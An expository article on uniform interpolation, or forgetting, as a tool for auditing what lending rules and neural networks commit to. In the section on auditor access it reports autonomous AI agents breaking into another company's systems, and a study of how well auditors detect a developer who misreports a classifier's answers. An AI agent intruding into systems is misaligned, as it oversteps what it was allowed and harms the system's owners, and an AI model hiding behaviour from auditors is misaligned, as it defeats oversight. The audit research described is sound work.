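# Summarising what a model commits to about chosen concepts

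## Theories, vocabularies and audits

Uniform interpolation is an operation in logic that takes a theory, meaning a set of statements in a formal language, and a list of chosen concepts. It returns a statement about those concepts alone that captures everything the theory implies about them. Researchers in knowledge representation, the branch of artificial intelligence that stores knowledge as explicit statements that machines can reason with, often call the operation forgetting because it removes every concept not on the list. It is useful to auditors because a set of rules can commit its owner to something that none of them states.

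A small lending theory shows how. It has three rules about any applicant for a loan:

- G → N: if the applicant belongs to group G, the applicant lives in one of the areas on a list, N.
- N → R: if the applicant lives in a listed area, the applicant is high risk, R.
- R → ¬A: if the applicant is high risk, the lender does not approve the application (A stands for approval and ¬ for "not").

Together, the rules imply G → ¬A, so every member of group G is refused a loan. Someone who searched for a rule about both G and loan decisions would find none, because no single rule contains both G and A.

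### What a theory states and what it implies

G, N, R and A are the theory's symbols. The arrow and the negation sign mean the same thing in every theory, while the letters mean nothing until someone gives them a meaning, which is why logicians call the letters non-logical symbols. For a theory this simple, an interpretation is a choice of true or false for each letter; the University of Strathclyde's *Propositional Logic*, a set of course notes, uses the word "valuation". Four letters allow sixteen interpretations, and only five of them satisfy the theory by making all three rules true:

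| G | N | R | A | The applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | false | a member of G, refused |
| false | true | true | false | a non-member from a listed area, refused |
| false | false | true | false | a non-member from elsewhere, high risk for some other reason, refused |
| false | false | false | false | a non-member from elsewhere, not high risk, refused anyway |
| false | false | false | true | a non-member from elsewhere, not high risk, approved |

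In none of the five rows are G and A both true. That is all it means for the theory to entail G → ¬A: the conclusion is true in every interpretation that makes the premises true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* traces this definition to Alfred Tarski's work of 1936. (Logic textbooks call a satisfying interpretation a "model" of the theory, which has nothing to do with the trained systems that machine learning calls models.)

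On this definition, a single counterexample is enough to show that a claim does not follow from the theory. The second row shows that the theory does not entail that everyone the lender refuses belongs to G. The fourth row is easier to overlook, because people tend to read "we refuse high-risk applicants" as a promise to approve the rest. The theory does not entail that the lender will approve them.

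Entailment also doesn't guarantee truth. If one member of G lives outside the listed areas, the first rule is false and the conclusion may be false too. That rule describes where people live, while the other two describe what the lender does. Without it, the remaining rules are consistent with an applicant who belongs to G, lives elsewhere, is not high risk and gets a loan. So the lender could disclose its complete written policy and nothing about G would follow. An auditor who knows the city will supply the missing link without noticing, just as anyone will infer from "Peter is Greg's mother's brother's son" that Peter is Greg's cousin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses that example for an inference that depends on the meanings of words and not on logical form alone. A formal theory yields such conclusions only if someone adds the background claim, and they are only as reliable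 as that claim.

An entailment also carries no information about why the rules are there, and in law the reason can decide the case. US credit regulations long recognised an "effects test", under which a plaintiff could challenge a neutral-looking policy for its disproportionate effect on a protected group. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed that test in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (CFPB, 2026), a final rule published on 22 April and effective ninety days later. Under the new text, neutral criteria breach the Act only if they are proxies for a protected characteristic, designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging people on that ground. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued over the change on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending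 Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the organisations representing them. If G is a protected group, a complaint under the old test could naturally have started from G → ¬A, but under the new rule that entailment is at most evidence of a proxy, and the complainant still has to show intent.

Anyone can follow the arrows by eye when there are three rules, but real collections often contain tens or even hundreds of thousands of statements, according to Jung and Knorr's (2025) survey of interpolation for knowledge representation. Their introductory example has three statements about cars: every car has a prime mover as a part; every prime mover is a diesel engine, a gas engine or an electric motor; and every car with an electric motor as a part is an electric car. It follows that every car either is an electric car or has a diesel or gas engine as a part. This conclusion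 appears in none of the three statements, and it doesn't use the terms "prime mover" and "electric motor".

### What an auditor wants from a summary

An auditor of the lender wants to know how group membership relates to approval and may not care how the lender draws up its list of areas. She therefore chooses a vocabulary, the set of non-logical symbols that may appear in the summary (logicians call this a signature). Her vocabulary is G and A, so N and R are hidden symbols. The theory's commitments in her vocabulary are the statements it entails that use only G and A.

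She wants all of those commitments, because a partial summary could omit the one that matters. She can't list them, because any theory entails infinitely many statements, most of them padding or rewordings (A → ¬G just rewords G → ¬A). She needs one finite statement that the theory implies and that implies all of these commitments. This is the strongest summary. For the lender it is G → ¬A, which a mechanical calculation produces by eliminating N and R.

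She also wants no irrelevant detail. Giving her the whole theory would satisfy the demand for completeness, because it implies all its own commitments. That would be fine with three rules, but with a hundred thousand she would still have to work out what they imply about her chosen concepts. According to Jung and Knorr, one of the main uses of the operation is to compute a summary for a small vocabulary, which exposes relations between the chosen symbols that the full collection obscures.

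A summary can also limit disclosure. The lender may regard its definition of high risk as a trade secret, and a summary in G and A does not contain it. Jung and Knorr describe the same use for publishing a body of knowledge without the symbols its owner wants to keep private, since the summary keeps as much as possible about everything else. The protection is limited, because someone who reads G → ¬A and already knows where members of G live can make a fair guess at the list of areas. If the lender calculates the summary, the auditor also has to trust the result or find some way to check it.

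All this assumes that there is a theory and that a strongest summary exists. Jung and Knorr warn that such a summary is not guaranteed to exist in the logics that practitioners use.

### Why a network has no statements to read

Many lenders would now leave the decision to a trained model, usually a neural network. A neural network is a long calculation whose inputs are numbers that describe a case. Each hidden neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds up the results, and passes on a simple function of the total, commonly the total itself if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network computes its outputs from the hidden neurons in much the same way. Large networks have many layers of hidden neurons, each feeding the next.

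Here is one small enough to write out. It has two inputs: n is 1 if the applicant lives in a listed area and 0 if not, and d is 1 if the applicant has missed a payment and 0 if not. It has two hidden neurons and one output, a score:

h₁ = max(0, n + d)

h₂ = max(0, d − n)

score = 0.5 − h₁ + h₂

The lender approves when the score is above zero. Four kinds of applicant are possible:

| n | d | h₁ | h₂ | Score | Decision |
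|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1.5 | refuse |

The decision depends only on the area. This would be hard to guess from the formulas, which give missed payments exactly as much weight as areas. Neither hidden neuron tracks the area either. The first is positive for anyone with a missed payment or a listed address. The second is positive only for people with a missed payment who live elsewhere, and for them the two neurons cancel out in the score.

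So N → ¬A is true of this network, provided that n = 1 stands for living in a listed area and a positive score stands for approval. (Whether the network therefore believes anything is a separate question.) None of its seven numbers, six weights and the constant 0.5, expresses N → ¬A by itself. The statement is true because of how the numbers combine, and running every case showed this. Although the network has no input for group membership, adding the background fact G → N gives G → ¬A, just as it did with the written rules.

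People do not normally pick a network's weights by hand. Training starts from more or less arbitrary weights and repeatedly adjusts them to give better outputs on a set of examples. The weights are not derived from an earlier document that sets out the rules. Unlike the lending theory, which omitted one sentence that it implied, a network contains none of the sentences that would state its commitments.

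This gets much worse as networks grow. With thirty yes-or-no inputs instead of two, the table would have more than a billion rows, and a network with thirty inputs is still tiny. OpenAI's *gpt oss* documents a language model, a network that takes in text and produces text, with 116.83 billion parameters (the general name for weights and constants like those above). The file that holds them is about 61 gibibytes of numbers.

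### Weights, activations and answers

How an auditor can summarise a network depends on what its owner lets her access. With the weights and the plan of which neuron feeds which, she can do the whole calculation herself. For the small network, she could fill in the table above and work out what follows from it with G → N, without asking the lender anything. With access to the activations, which are the values that hidden neurons take on a particular case (the h₁ and h₂ columns), she gets the intermediate results for the applicants she tries, but not the formulas behind them. With access only to answers, she submits applicants and gets back the last column. Each kind of access includes the next, since anyone who has the weights can compute the activations, and anyone who can follow the activations through to the output also has the answers.

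Policy papers usually speak of white-box, grey-box and black-box access, but they use these terms inconsistently, especially "grey-box". Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, use "grey-box" for limited access to internals, including hidden activations. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) classifies access to activations as white-box, along with access to weights. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a grey-box investigator has logs, prompts and records of what an AI agent did, but no access to internals. Naming what the auditor can access is therefore safer than relying on these terms.

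According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most current third-party evaluations have access only to a model's answers. Charnock and colleagues explain why companies withhold the rest. Deeper access could help someone steal the weights, tamper with the model or reverse-engineer it, and even the probabilities that a language model assigns to words can reveal details of its architecture. They think technical and legal safeguards can probably manage these risks, for instance an interface that lets an evaluator run certain internal analyses without holding the weights.

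How much an auditor loses by seeing only a model's answers depends on what she wants to find out. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small networks to act as auditors and varied the information the networks received. One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between two groups in a classifier's average prediction, for small classifiers with five inputs. Access to the hidden layers as well as the answers reduced the typical error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while asking more questions reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditing network was reasonably large. This is expected, because the gap is a property of the classifier's answers.

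A second task gave the opposite result. In this task, a dishonest developer sometimes reported the classifier's response to a different input, chosen to flip the prediction and to be hard to spot. Auditing networks that saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than chance at telling manipulated responses from honest ones, however many queries they had. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, access to the raw score behind the answer added 0.08 on average, and access to all the hidden layers added about 0.11 more. These gains were real but left detection well short of reliable. The figures are lower bounds, because a better method might detect more with the same access. No auditing network in the study received the weights.

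A fairness gap is also easier to establish than a commitment. The gap is an average, so an auditor can estimate it from a decent sample of answers. The commitment G → ¬A allows no exceptions, so one approved member of G refutes it, but even a thousand refusals in a row don't prove it unless the auditor has tried every case.

Owners also set terms that no scheme of access levels captures. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) announced that four outside organisations would begin assessments on the company's premises. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. The terms were even tighter in an earlier case, after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI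 models. Goyal and colleagues recount that the only outside investigation consisted of three researchers spending six days at OpenAI's offices. The two sides had agreed on seven questions in advance, and the investigators could not query the main model involved.

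## The strongest summary in a chosen vocabulary

Whether G → ¬A really is the strongest summary of the lending rules depends on what exactly "strongest summary" means. The logicians' name for it is uniform interpolant. Write φ for the theory, with its rules joined by "and", and V for the auditor's vocabulary. A statement χ is a uniform interpolant of φ for V if it meets three conditions, which Koopmann, Wernhard and Wolter (2025), in *Interpolation in Classical Propositional Logic*, state in a slightly more general form:

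- Soundness: φ entails χ.
- Vocabulary: χ contains no non-logical symbols outside V.
- Completeness: χ entails every statement in V that φ entails.

Each condition excludes something the auditor would not want. The lending rules are sound and complete, but they contain N and R. The statement ¬A, "the lender approves nobody", uses only permitted symbols and entails everything the rules entail about G and A. But it is not sound, because the rules let the lender approve a non-member who lives elsewhere and is not high risk. A statement that is always true, such as "A or not A", is sound and uses only permitted symbols, but it does not entail G → ¬A.

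Any two summaries χ₁ and χ₂ that meet the conditions are logically equivalent, meaning that they are true in exactly the same interpretations. Since χ₂ is sound and stays within V, it is one of the statements in V that φ entails. χ₁ is complete, so it entails every such statement, including χ₂. The same argument with the names swapped shows that χ₂ entails χ₁, and two statements that entail each other are equivalent. They may still be worded differently, as "G → ¬A" and "not both G and A" are. If a lender and an auditor each calculate a summary from the same rules and vocabulary, and the results are not equivalent, at least one of them has made a mistake.

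### Crossing out the hidden columns

In propositional logic, the logic of true-or-false letters joined by "and", "or", "not" and "if", a uniform interpolant always exists, and it's easy to see why in a table. The lending rules have five satisfying interpretations. Cross out the columns for N and R, and only three different rows remain:

| G | A | How many of the five rows reduce to this one |
|---|---|---|
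| true | false | 1 |
| false | false | 3 |
| false | true | 1 |

The row where G and A are both true is missing. G → ¬A is true in the three remaining rows and false in the missing one, so it describes exactly those three. This crossing-out is called projection, a term from geometry, where a shadow keeps an object's outline but loses its depth.

The same method works for any propositional theory φ. We project the interpretations that satisfy φ onto V and write a statement χ that is true in exactly the resulting rows. Such a statement always exists, because we can describe each row in full and join the descriptions with "or". The statement uses only vocabulary from V, and it is sound because every interpretation that satisfies φ projects to one of these rows.

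To show completeness, let ψ be any statement in V that φ entails, and take any interpretation that makes χ true. Its values for V form one of the remaining rows, so some interpretation with the same values for V satisfies φ and therefore makes ψ true. Since ψ contains only symbols in V, it is also true in the original interpretation. So χ entails ψ.

According to Wang (2015), in *On Forgetting in Tractable Propositional Fragments*, a formula is the result of forgetting some symbols in a theory exactly when the interpretations that satisfy it are those that agree with some satisfying interpretation of the theory on all the other symbols.

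Projection is meant to discard information. Three of the five original rows describe refused non-members, and they look the same in the summary. An auditor who cares about addresses can add N to her vocabulary, and the strongest summary then becomes two rules, G → N and N → ¬A.

### Eliminating N and R by calculation

A table for forty symbols has about a trillion rows, so programs usually work on the formula instead. A choice of values for the other symbols survives the projection if it satisfies φ with the hidden symbol p true, or with p false. That gives a formula for forgetting p:

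forget(φ, p) = φ[p/true] ∨ φ[p/false]

Here φ[p/true] is what results from writing "true" in place of every p in φ, and φ[p/false] likewise with "false". The sign ∨ means "or", and ∧ means "and". The lending theory is

φ = (G → N) ∧ (N → R) ∧ (R → ¬A)

Start with N. If N is true, G → N holds automatically and N → R amounts to R, so the theory reduces to R ∧ (R → ¬A), or more simply R ∧ ¬A. If N is false, G → N amounts to ¬G and N → R holds automatically, which leaves ¬G ∧ (R → ¬A). Joining the two cases gives

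(R ∧ ¬A) ∨ (¬G ∧ (R → ¬A))

which simplifies to (G → R) ∧ (R → ¬A). Now R. If R is true, this reduces to ¬A. If R is false, it reduces to ¬G. The result is ¬A ∨ ¬G, another way of writing G → ¬A.

Forgetting a symbol differs from deleting it. If the lender deleted every rule that contains N or R, it would have no rules left to publish, but it would still be committed to refusing every member of G. Deleting only the symbols can be worse. In an example from Koopmann and colleagues, the theory is "p or q, and not p". Deleting q leaves "p, and not p", a contradiction, whereas the correct summary in the vocabulary of p is "not p". Deleting symbols does work if the theory is a list of alternatives, each a conjunction of symbols and negated symbols in which no symbol appears both negated and unnegated. The table of satisfying interpretations is such a list, so deleting its columns is safe.

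Resolution reaches the same answer by a different route, and it suits theories that consist of many separate rules. The method needs each rule in the form of a clause, a set of symbols and negated symbols joined by "or":

¬G ∨ N

¬N ∨ R

¬R ∨ ¬A

Resolution combines a clause that contains p with one that contains ¬p to derive a new clause with everything else in the two. This is sound because if p is true, something else in the clause with ¬p must be true, and if p is false, something else in the clause with p must be true. Forgetting p means applying this step to every such pair and then discarding all the clauses that contain p or ¬p.

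The only pair to resolve on N is ¬G ∨ N and ¬N ∨ R, which gives ¬G ∨ R. Discarding the two parent clauses leaves ¬G ∨ R and ¬R ∨ ¬A. These are the only pair to resolve on R, and they give ¬G ∨ ¬A, which is again G → ¬A.

It may seem reckless to throw the parent clauses away. Koopmann and colleagues prove that it is not, by reducing resolution to the substitution formula. Let Φ₁ be the clauses without p in either form. Let Φ₂ be what remains of the clauses that contain p after removing p from them, and Φ₃ what remains of those with ¬p after removing ¬p. The whole theory is then equivalent to

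Φ₁ ∧ (Φ₂ ∨ p) ∧ (Φ₃ ∨ ¬p)

This reduces to Φ₁ ∧ Φ₃ when p is true and to Φ₁ ∧ Φ₂ when p is false. Joining the two cases with "or" gives Φ₁ ∧ (Φ₂ ∨ Φ₃). Multiplying out the bracket produces one clause for each pairing of a clause from Φ₂ with a clause from Φ₃. These are exactly the clauses that resolution derives.

If a hidden symbol appears only negated or only unnegated, its clauses have nothing to resolve with, so they disappear without replacement. An auditor who hid G and kept N, R and A would lose G → N entirely. This is correct because the rule doesn't restrict N, R and A on their own, since any combination of their values is allowed for an applicant who doesn't belong to G.

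The order of elimination doesn't affect the meaning of the result, but it can affect its length. Wang gives a theory of four clauses with two hidden symbols, p and q. Forgetting p and then q leaves three clauses, "a → b", "a → c" and "a → (b or c)", the last of which is redundant. Forgetting q first leaves only the first two.

### How elimination enlarges a formula

Each elimination in the lending example happens to shorten the theory, but elimination can also lengthen it. The substitution formula doubles the number of copies of the theory for each hidden symbol, so ten hidden symbols produce 1,024 copies before simplification. With resolution, if m clauses contain p and n contain ¬p, eliminating p replaces those m + n clauses with up to mn new ones. In the lending rules, m = n = 1 at each step, so one clause replaces two. If m = n = 10, up to 100 clauses replace 20, and the next elimination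 starts from the larger set.

The summary can be much larger than the original set of rules. In an example adapted from Wang, a lender refuses anyone who fails all of twenty checks, and an applicant can fail each check through their own record or their partner's. This takes 41 rules, one for the refusal and two for each check. Forgetting the twenty "fails the check" symbols leaves a separate refusal rule for every way of choosing "own" or "partner" across the twenty checks, which makes 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, rules. None of them is redundant. Like the original 41, they are all Horn rules, which have a conjunction of conditions and at most one conclusion. Wang proves that the result of forgetting from Horn rules can always be expressed in Horn rules, but the proof does not limit how many are needed.

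Much of this growth comes from writing the summary as a list of rules. A single formula expresses the million rules: the lender refuses if, for every check, the applicant's own record or the partner's fails it. So a summary that is enormous as a list of rules may be short as a formula with nested brackets. But a short formula probably doesn't always exist. Koopmann and colleagues show that if it did, every problem in the class NP, roughly those whose solutions are easy to check, would have circuits of moderate size. Complexity theorists consider that very improbable, although nobody has ruled it out.

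The summary stays manageable if no clause in the theory contains more than two symbols. Resolution then never produces a longer clause, and a vocabulary of k symbols allows only on the order of k² clauses that short. The lending rules are of this type, so even a chain of thousands of similar rules would have a manageable summary.

### Hidden quantities

Lenders also have rules about amounts. Suppose a lender keeps a reserve of h million. Its internal rules require the reserve to be at least twice x, the sum it lends without security, and at most 10 − y, where y is the sum it has tied up in branches:

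h ≥ 2x

h ≤ 10 − y

The auditor's vocabulary is x and y, and h is hidden. Since 2x is at most h and h is at most 10 − y, it follows that 2x ≤ 10 − y, or

2x + y ≤ 10

This is sound and complete. If x and y satisfy the inequality, then h = 2x satisfies both rules, so a suitable reserve exists for exactly these pairs. The two rules define a region in three dimensions, and 2x + y ≤ 10 describes its projection onto the plane of x and y. The method is called Fourier–Motzkin elimination, after Joseph Fourier, who described it in the 1820s, and Theodore Motzkin, who rediscovered it in the 1930s.

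The method works for any finite set of linear inequalities. It first rearranges every inequality that contains h so that h stands alone on one side. Each is then either a lower bound, L ≤ h, or an upper bound, h ≤ U. A value of h that satisfies them all exists exactly when the largest lower bound is no greater than the smallest upper bound. Which bounds these are depends on the values of the other quantities, so the method requires L ≤ U for every lower bound L and every upper bound U. With m lower and n upper bounds, this replaces m + n inequalities with mn, some of which may be redundant.

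Eliminating a hidden quantity with ten lower bounds and ten upper bounds replaces those twenty inequalities with a hundred, one for each pair. If half of those are lower bounds on the next hidden quantity and half are upper bounds, eliminating it gives 2,500, and a third elimination with the same even split gives 1,562,500. If a hidden quantity has no upper bound, eliminating it also removes all its lower bounds, because a large enough value always satisfies them.

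The resemblance to resolution arises because implications can be read as inequalities. *Dual Forgetting Operators* (Doherty and Szałas, 2023) points out that if false is 0 and true is 1, p → q holds exactly when the value of p is at most the value of q. The lending rules then form the chain G ≤ N ≤ R ≤ 1 − A. N has one lower bound, G, and one upper bound, R, so eliminating it leaves G ≤ R ≤ 1 − A. Eliminating R then leaves G ≤ 1 − A, so G and A can't both be 1.

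If a hidden quantity has to be a whole number, the result of Fourier–Motzkin elimination is still sound but not always complete. For example, if h counts branches, x ≤ 2h and 2h ≤ x together force x to be even. Eliminating h gives only x ≤ x, which places no restriction on x.

### One conclusion or all of them

A uniform interpolant implies every conclusion that follows from the premise and can be stated in the chosen vocabulary. Auditors often care about only one conclusion, and then a weaker statement is enough. If a premise φ entails a conclusion ψ, a Craig interpolant is a statement that follows from φ, implies ψ, and uses only symbols that φ and ψ share.

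Suppose the lender's file on an applicant records three facts: the applicant lives in a listed area, is high risk, and has missed a payment (D). The premise is N ∧ R ∧ D. A regulator accepts a refusal if the applicant is high risk, or has missed a payment, or already has a loan elsewhere (L). The conclusion is R ∨ D ∨ L, and the file plainly entails it. The shared symbols are R and D. Apart from rewordings there are four Craig interpolants, and an example of Koopmann and colleagues has the same structure:

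R ∧ D, R, D, and R ∨ D

Each of them explains why the refusal is acceptable without mentioning the address or the loan elsewhere, but only R ∧ D is the uniform interpolant. If the regulator later requires both a high risk rating and a missed payment, an auditor who recorded R ∧ D could still show that the refusal complies, while one who recorded only R could not.

In propositional logic, a Craig interpolant exists whenever one statement entails another, and uniform interpolation gives a quick proof. The file doesn't mention L, so if it entails R ∨ D ∨ L, it must do so even when L is false. It therefore entails R ∨ D, which is in the shared vocabulary. By completeness, the uniform interpolant R ∧ D also entails R ∨ D, which in turn entails the conclusion R ∨ D ∨ L. R ∧ D is the strongest Craig interpolant and R ∨ D is the weakest. In general, eliminating the premise's private symbols gives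 the strongest interpolant, and requiring the conclusion to hold for every value of its own private symbols gives the weakest.

Craig interpolants are practical because a program can extract them from a proof. Koopmann and colleagues describe how to do this for a resolution proof by attaching a small formula to each step. The resulting interpolant is at most about five times as large as the number of steps, so a short proof guarantees a short interpolant. However, the result depends on the proof. In the refusal example, a proof that goes through the risk rating yields R, and a proof that goes through the missed payment yields D. Both are correct, but neither captures everything the file implies about R and D.

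Jung and Knorr recommend Craig interpolants for explaining a single entailment, because these interpolants express the reason in terms that the premise and conclusion share. They add that Craig interpolants exist in more cases than uniform ones do. But Craig interpolants can't replace uniform ones for an auditor who doesn't yet know what she is looking for, because she has to supply the conclusion first.

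### What follows and what would suffice

The formula for forgetting joins its two cases with "or". Joining them with "and" gives a different operation:

φ[p/true] ∧ φ[p/false]

The weakest statement without p that guarantees φ is called the weakest sufficient condition. It is true when φ holds for both values of p, so it is written ∀p φ, "for all values of p, φ". The strongest consequence of φ without p, which is what forgetting p gives, is ∃p φ, "for some value of p, φ". The sufficient condition entails φ, and φ entails the consequence.

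The two can differ a great deal. Doherty and Szałas imagine a physical system whose operators must keep the temperature low or the pressure low. The temperature sensor breaks, and the operators want to eliminate temperature from the rule. The rule holds at any pressure if the temperature is low, and otherwise only if the pressure is low. Joining these two cases with "or" gives a statement that is always true, so the rule has no consequences about pressure alone. Joining them with "and" gives "the pressure is low".

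Doherty and Szałas regard the second result as a useful complement to ordinary forgetting, which they say leaves the operators "empty-handed". They are right if the result is meant as advice to the operators, because keeping the pressure low satisfies the rule whatever the temperature is. But the rule doesn't entail low pressure, so an auditor who listed "the pressure is low" among the system's commitments would be reporting a commitment that nobody has made.

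For the lending rules, the strongest consequence about G and A is G → ¬A, while the weakest sufficient condition is a contradiction. If N is true and R is false, N → R fails whatever G and A are, so no consistent statement about G and A can guarantee that the rules hold.

Finding what would guarantee a particular outcome under the given rules is usually more informative. Doherty and Szałas write this condition as ∀(theory → outcome), where the "for all" covers every symbol outside the vocabulary. If the outcome is refusal and the only permitted symbol is G, the condition is G, because belonging to the group is enough for refusal under these rules. The strongest consequence of a refusal in the same vocabulary is empty, because the lender may refuse both members and non-members.

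A program that can forget can also find sufficient conditions by working with negations. Del-Pinto and Schmidt (2018), in *ABox Abduction via Forgetting in ALC (Long Version)*, use this for abduction, the search for hypotheses that would explain an observation. To see the steps with the lending rules, suppose an auditor wants to explain a refusal in terms of G and N.

She adds A, the opposite of the observation, to the rules and forgets R and A. An approved applicant isn't high risk, so they don't live in a listed area and therefore don't belong to G. The strongest consequence is ¬N ∧ ¬G, and negating it gives N ∨ G, meaning that the applicant lives in a listed area or belongs to G. The rules already imply that every member of G lives in a listed area, so G adds nothing. Del-Pinto and Schmidt remove such redundant parts before the negation, because a user could otherwise mistake them for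 independent explanations. Here that leaves N, the weakest hypothesis about G and N that explains the refusal under the lender's rules.

Sufficient conditions can also reveal facts that someone is not allowed to ask about. In another example from Doherty and Szałas, an employee in human resources is not allowed to ask a colleague about addiction. She believes that anyone who frequently declines to drive either dislikes driving or is potentially addicted. Eliminating addiction from the vocabulary gives her the weakest condition that implies the colleague is potentially addicted, which is that the colleague frequently declines to drive and likes driving. Both are harmless to ask about. Her belief is not very reliable, so neither is the inference, but an auditor could use the same calculation to find which permitted inputs are enough to reveal a forbidden one.

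### From Boole to Lin and Reiter

George Boole eliminated symbols from logical premises in *The Laws of Thought* (1854). He wrote logic as algebra, with 1 for everything and 0 for nothing, and put a premise in the form f(x) = 0. Eliminating x gave f(1)f(0) = 0. In modern terms, f is the negation of the premise φ, so the second equation means that f is false, and φ therefore true, for at least one value of x. This is written φ[x/true] ∨ φ[x/false].

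Resolution was developed later, in stages. Koopmann and colleagues trace its basic step in propositional logic to Archie Blake in 1937. They credit Edward Samson and Rolf Mueller with a 1955 procedure that removes symbols one by one, in a mirror-image form that works on alternatives instead of clauses. In 1965, J. Alan Robinson extended resolution to first-order logic, which can make statements about all or some objects in a domain.

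William Craig proved the interpolation theorem for first-order logic in 1957. The theorem guarantees an interpolant for each entailment separately, but it does not guarantee that one statement serves them all. This difference matters in other logics but hardly matters in classical propositional logic, where a finite vocabulary allows only finitely many statements that differ in meaning, so the strongest summary is the conjunction of all those that follow.

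Andrew Pitts proved in 1992 that intuitionistic propositional logic has uniform interpolants. This logic does not assume that every statement is either true or false, so one can't eliminate a symbol by considering only those two cases. Pitts instead had to construct the interpolants by analysing proofs. Others have since covered many modal logics, which deal with notions such as necessity and knowledge. *Uniform interpolation via nested sequents and hypersequents* (2021) extends the proof-based approach to some of them. *Uniform Interpolation in Distributed Knowledge Modal Logics* (2026) proves that uniform interpolants exist for six logics that describe what a group would know if its members pooled their information.

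Fangzhen Lin and Raymond Reiter introduced the idea to artificial intelligence in 1994, calling it forgetting. According to Delgrande's *A Knowledge Level Account of Forgetting* (2017), they wanted an agent acting in a changing world to be able to drop information about earlier actions and states without losing what that information implies about the present and future. They distinguished forgetting a fact from forgetting a relation. Suppose a theory states that John is a student and that every student has a library card. After forgetting the fact that John is a student, the theory still implies that John has a library card and that every other student has one. After forgetting the relation "is a student", it implies only that John has a card. Neither kind of forgetting makes the theory imply that John is not a student.

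Delgrande defines the result of forgetting some symbols as the set of all consequences of the theory that do not contain those symbols. This agrees with Boole's formula for propositional theories, but it also applies to any logic with a notion of consequence, whatever form its statements take. He objects to treating Boole's formula as the definition. He argues that it is a way of computing the result in propositional logic, much as resolution is a way of testing consistency, and that it gives wrong answers in modal logic. An auditor still needs a finite summary, however, and Lin and Reiter had already noticed that one may not exist, because the result of forgetting a relation cannot always be written in first-order logic.

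## When no finite summary exists or it is too large

In propositional logic the auditor can always get a finite summary, but in first-order logic one may not exist. A first-order interpretation may contain infinitely many objects, and a theory can have consequences about longer and longer chains of them.

Two sentences are enough to cause trouble. In an example from Konev, Walther and Wolter (2009), in *Forgetting and uniform interpolation in large-scale description logic terminologies*, every elephant is a mammal, and every mammal has a mother that is a mammal. Suppose the auditor's vocabulary is "elephant" and "has as mother", so that "mammal" is hidden. The theory has these commitments:

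- Every elephant has a mother.
- Every elephant has a mother who has a mother.
- Every elephant has a mother who has a mother who has a mother.

The list never ends, and each item is stronger than the one before. The single sentence "every elephant has a mother that is an elephant" implies them all, and it is true. But the theory doesn't entail it, because the two original sentences allow an elephant to have a giraffe for a mother.

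### Description logics

Most of the detailed results about such cases concern description logics, which are languages for describing concepts (classes, such as elephants) and roles (relations, such as having someone as a mother). Most are fragments of first-order logic restricted enough that a program can decide what follows from what. A theory in a description logic is called an ontology, and it consists mainly of statements of the form C ⊑ D, "every C is a D". OWL, the standard web language for ontologies, is based on description logics.

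Two of these languages matter here. EL is small and fast to reason with, and ALC adds negation and what comes with it:

| Notation | Meaning | In EL? | In ALC? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⊤ | anything at all | yes | yes |
| C ⊓ D | both a C and a D | yes | yes |
| ∃r.C | has an r-successor that is a C | yes | yes |
| ¬C | not a C | no | yes |
| C ⊔ D | a C or a D | no | yes |
| ∀r.C | has only r-successors that are Cs | no | yes |

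An r-successor of something is anything the role r links it to, so an elephant's successor under "has as mother" is its mother. With A for elephant, B for mammal and r for "has as mother", the theory is A ⊑ B (every elephant is a mammal) and B ⊑ ∃r.B (every mammal has a mammal as its mother), which can be written in EL. The commitments are A ⊑ ∃r.⊤, A ⊑ ∃r.∃r.⊤, and so on.

Lutz and Wolter (2011) prove in *Foundations for Uniform Interpolation and Forgetting in Expressive Description Logics* that no finite set of ALC statements can summarise this theory. Suppose a finite set contains only statements that follow from the theory. Whether each statement holds of an animal depends only on what lies within a limited number of steps along the role, so some number m is the limit for the whole set. Suppose also that an elephant has exactly m maternal ancestors, none of them elephants, and that the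 last has no mother. Within m steps of the elephant, this line is indistinguishable from an endless line of mammals, which satisfies the theory, so every statement in the set holds of the elephant. The statements also hold of the ancestors, because the theory requires nothing of an animal that is neither an elephant nor a mammal. The whole set is therefore true of this family. But the theory requires the elephant to have an ancestor m + 1 steps back, and it has none, so the set is incomplete.

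According to Jung and Knorr, even full first-order logic has no statement that does the job.

When a theory has no finite summary, the cause is often a loop like the one in "every mammal has a mother that is a mammal". But Lutz and Wolter give a theory of three statements, with no loop, that has no summary in ALC for a certain vocabulary. Jung and Knorr point out that the same theory does have a summary in EL. ALC can express more commitments than EL, so a summary in ALC has more to cover.

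The choice of language also affects what a successful summary leaves out. Suppose every loan has a guarantor who is a manager and a guarantor who is not, and the auditor hides "manager". It follows that every loan has at least two guarantors. But ALC can't express "at least two", and by a result of Lutz and Wolter the strongest summary in ALC is only that every loan has a guarantor. That summary is complete in the technical sense, because it implies every consequence about loans and guarantors that ALC can express. An auditor who wants to know whether one guarantor is ever enough needs a language that can express "at least two".

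### The cost of finding out and of writing it down

Ideally, a program would check whether a summary exists before trying to compute it. Jung and Knorr report that this check is ExpTime-complete for EL and 2ExpTime-complete for ALC. Roughly, the worst-case time grows like 2ⁿ for an EL theory of length n and like 2 to the power 2ⁿ for an ALC theory, and no algorithm can do fundamentally better. In each language, this is one exponential more than the time needed to check a single entailment.

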